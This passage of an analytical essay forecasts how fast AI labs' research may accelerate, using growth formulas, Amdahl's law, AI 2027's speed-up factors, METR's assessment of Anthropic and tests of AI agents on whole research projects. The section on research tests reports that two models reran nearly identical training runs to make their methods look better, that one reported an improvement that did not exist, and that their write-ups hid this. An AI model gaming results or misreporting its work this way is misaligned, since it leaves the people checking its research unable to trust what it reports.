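T = ln(1 + gW) / g

If speed doubles every year, g is ln 2, or about 0.69, and three years of work at the original speed take 1.6 years. If the work turns out to be twice as large, it takes 2.4 years, so the overrun ratio is 1.46 rather than 2. When the lab finishes the first three years of work, it is working at 3.1 times its original speed, and it completes the other three in about nine months.

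| Speed doubles every | Three years of work take | Six years of work take | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.0 years | 6.0 years | 2.00 |
| Two years | 2.1 years | 3.2 years | 1.58 |
| One year | 1.6 years | 2.4 years | 1.46 |
| Six months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.36 |

Builders work at a fairly steady speed, so a forecaster can treat their overrun ratios as errors in estimating the amount of work and apply them to W instead of to the calendar. If OpenAI expected its speed to double every year, its 29-month schedule contains 6.3 years of work at its October 2025 speed. With 50% more work, OpenAI would take 35 months and finish in September 2028, about nine months earlier than the June 2029 date that comes from stretching the schedule by 50%.

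The same assumption can also cause a delay if speed grows more slowly than expected. If OpenAI counted on yearly doubling and its speed doubled only every two years, the original 6.3 years of work would take 40 months. With no growth in speed, the work would take 75 months and finish in early 2032. Acceleration makes a lab's schedule less sensitive to underestimating the work but more sensitive to overestimating future speed, and the overrun records contain no examples of the second error.

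Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI allowed for acceleration when it chose March 2028. If it planned 29 months of work at constant speed, but its research speed doubled every year, it would finish 1.5 times the planned work by about August 2027.

### Steps that AI cannot speed up

Newman, who offered Hofstadter's law as a prior against *AI 2027*, also objected that some steps of research will not get faster. He based this on Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to describe the limits of running a program on many processors. If a share p of the work goes s times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

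1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes two thirds of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes 2.5 times faster. The whole job can never exceed three times its original speed, however fast those two thirds become, because the remaining third takes as long as before.

Suppose that one of the three years in the earlier example is a step that AI cannot accelerate, such as waiting for a new data centre, and that it comes last. With speed doubling every year, the other two years of work take 1.25 years, for a total of 2.25. If both the work and the wait double, the work takes 1.9 years and the wait takes two, for a total of 3.9. The overrun ratio is 1.74, compared with 1.46 when AI could accelerate everything. If the wait comes first instead, and AI keeps improving during it, the total goes from 1.8 years to 2.8, a ratio of 1.57.

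Applying this calculation to a real lab requires a list of the steps and the time each one takes. Epoch AI has drawn up a first list of more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. It asks readers to report missing tasks, which is sensible because Newman worried about work that nobody had listed.

Amdahl's law may also set too low a limit on the speed-up, because researchers can change how they work when one step becomes much faster. Kwa, a METR researcher who tried to infer the speed-up of Anthropic's staff from how much code they produce, reasons that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each piece of code still needs the same amount of other work, even instant coding can only double the output of code. Output per engineer at Anthropic has risen far more than that. Perhaps researchers now test ideas that they would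 once have thought through first, or much of the new code has little value. One commenter on Kwa's post said that faster coding let them test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

### The speed-up factors in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* uses a different calculation for the stages after a superhuman coder. It estimates how long each stage would take if humans did all the research, then divides that time by how many times faster AI would make the research. The table gives its central estimates. The last column is calculated by assuming that speed rises by a constant percentage for each unit of progress within a stage.

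| Stage | Human-only time | Speed-up factor, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 5 months |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.5 months |
| To superintelligence in all fields | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months |

About 118 years of human research therefore fit into ten months, close to the story's timeline of March to December 2027. The last stage contains four fifths of the work but takes only a fifth of the calendar time. The first stage has the least work but takes the longest because research is slowest then.

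With this method, doubling all three human-only times would double the forecast from ten months to twenty. Research speed in the forecast depends on which milestone the lab has reached, so a lab that needs twice as much work to reach the next milestone also waits twice as long for the faster research that comes with it. In the e^(gt) formula, speed rises with time regardless of how much work is needed, so doubling the work less than doubles the time.

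Both descriptions are partly right. Labs add chips every year whether or not their research goes well, but they get better AI researchers only by making progress. So if a lab with three years of work left found that it had six, the overrun ratio would probably fall between 1.46 and 2, before counting any fixed steps.

The speed-up factors affect the date as much as the human-only times do. Halving every factor would again double the ten months to twenty. Steps that AI cannot shorten matter more here than in a slower project, because the rest of the schedule is so short. If each stage included a three-month training run of this kind, the total would nearly double, to 19 months. In 2026 the forecasters added retraining time to their model, which made very fast progress less likely.

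### Evidence that research has sped up

The best evidence that a lab's research is accelerating is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of 2.5 full-time employees to the work for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and studied internal figures for benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

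Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says that last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The 1.9 compares average speeds in two periods, but g depends on how speed changed within the second. Anthropic's speed could have jumped to 1.9 in October 2025 and stayed there, in which case g is now zero. It could instead have grown smoothly from 1.0 over the following year. To average 1.9, speed would then have had to double about every seven months, and it would now be 3.2 times the old speed. Work that would take three years at today's speed would take the full three years in the first case, and 1.3 years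 in the second if that growth continued.

More data points would help separate these cases, but many come from models Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though Anthropic had judged otherwise. So even people with internal data disagree about when the acceleration became large.

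*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against Newman's argument, since a large fixed step would be such a bottleneck. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

Doubling the overall pace requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability comes from both better methods and more training computation, so if computation grows at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress grows with the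 square root of labour, so methods improving two to three times as fast would need four to nine times the labour. The easiest improvements also run out sooner at a faster pace, so she estimates the current speed-up of researchers at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

Cotra's argument affects both terms of the formula. If good ideas become harder to find, W grows as the lab works, and AI has to multiply researchers' labour by more each year to keep the overall pace at twice its old rate. But she also argues that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The figure of ten depends on her assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. The staff reports give it only limited support, because people may count time saved on tasks they would not otherwise have done.

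A pilot experiment comes closer to measuring growth in speed, because it compares an older model with a newer one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If the two models were six months apart, speed on this task would be doubling about every seven months. However, participants only had to improve a single number that someone else had already chosen. A whole research programme would speed up at that rate only if every other step did too.

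### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

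If the 26% of work that AI leads took no time at all and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law implies that research would speed up by a factor of only 1.35. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise what Claude does. As the share approaches 100%, small changes in it produce large changes in the speed-up. Under the same assumptions, automating 90% of the work gives a speed-up of 10 and automating 95% gives 20, so small errors in Todd's extrapolation would produce very different dates.

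In the September 2026 post that declared the research intern finished, OpenAI reported that people had intervened in more than half of its agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This shows that the agents' independence is limited, but it doesn't measure how much time they save. A person who has to step in twice during an eight-hour task may still save most of the day.

In the company's November figures, which Udinmwen reports, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. If each kind of work took half of a team's time, and every success removed the need for a person, the team would work 2.1 times as fast. Perfect scores on the checks would raise this only to 2.7, because inference coding would then take up all the remaining time. Progress on tasks that AI already does well therefore adds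 less and less to speed.

Kahn reports that OpenAI also estimates its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, total labour would have quadrupled, and methods would improve twice as fast under Cotra's assumption about labour and experiments. But the estimate measures work done rather than discoveries made, and an agent's day may not be worth the same as a person's.

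### Tests of whole research projects

Two studies gave AI agents a complete research problem instead of one step. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that asked agents to invent a training method. The goal was to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had never seen the paper on this technique. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

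Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training, and it achieved only 15% when compared at equal training time and counting only changes within the rules. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model reported one. Both models reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better, and their write-ups disclosed little or nothing about this. People would therefore have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents save.

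Two newer models had probably seen the paper during training, but that did not fully solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra scored best by partly rebuilding the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and stopped after several failed experiments. This suggests that implementing an idea remains difficult, as does thinking of one. The test covers a single invention and measures ability at one date. Epoch AI plans to repeat it with more cases. A series of scores would show how fast the ability is growing, but not how much time it saves a lab.

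*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on research with no score to improve. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for computing to answer each question and write a paper. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

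The agent did all the engineering without help, but both reviewers firmly rejected the result, scoring it 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agent dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. It spent less than half of its budget for model use and finished with hours to spare, although neither paper had ever passed its own automated reviews. Those reviews had included many of the faults the human reviewers later raised, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

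The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models have come out since. Two of the researchers, Newman and Narayanan, had argued earlier that automating research would be slow. But Kirgis and colleagues released one of the agent's papers and its logs, so other experts can check the judgment that the work was poor.

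These failures are compatible with METR's finding, because Anthropic's researchers choose questions and abandon dead ends themselves while Claude does much of the engineering. But they conflict with a simple reading of Cotra's tenfold figure. By Amdahl's law, researchers can work ten times as fast only if the parts that AI doesn't speed up used to take at most a tenth of their time. Choosing questions and judging results surely took more than that. Either AI already helps people make these judgments faster, which neither test of unaided agents could detect, or the true speed-up is well below tenfold.
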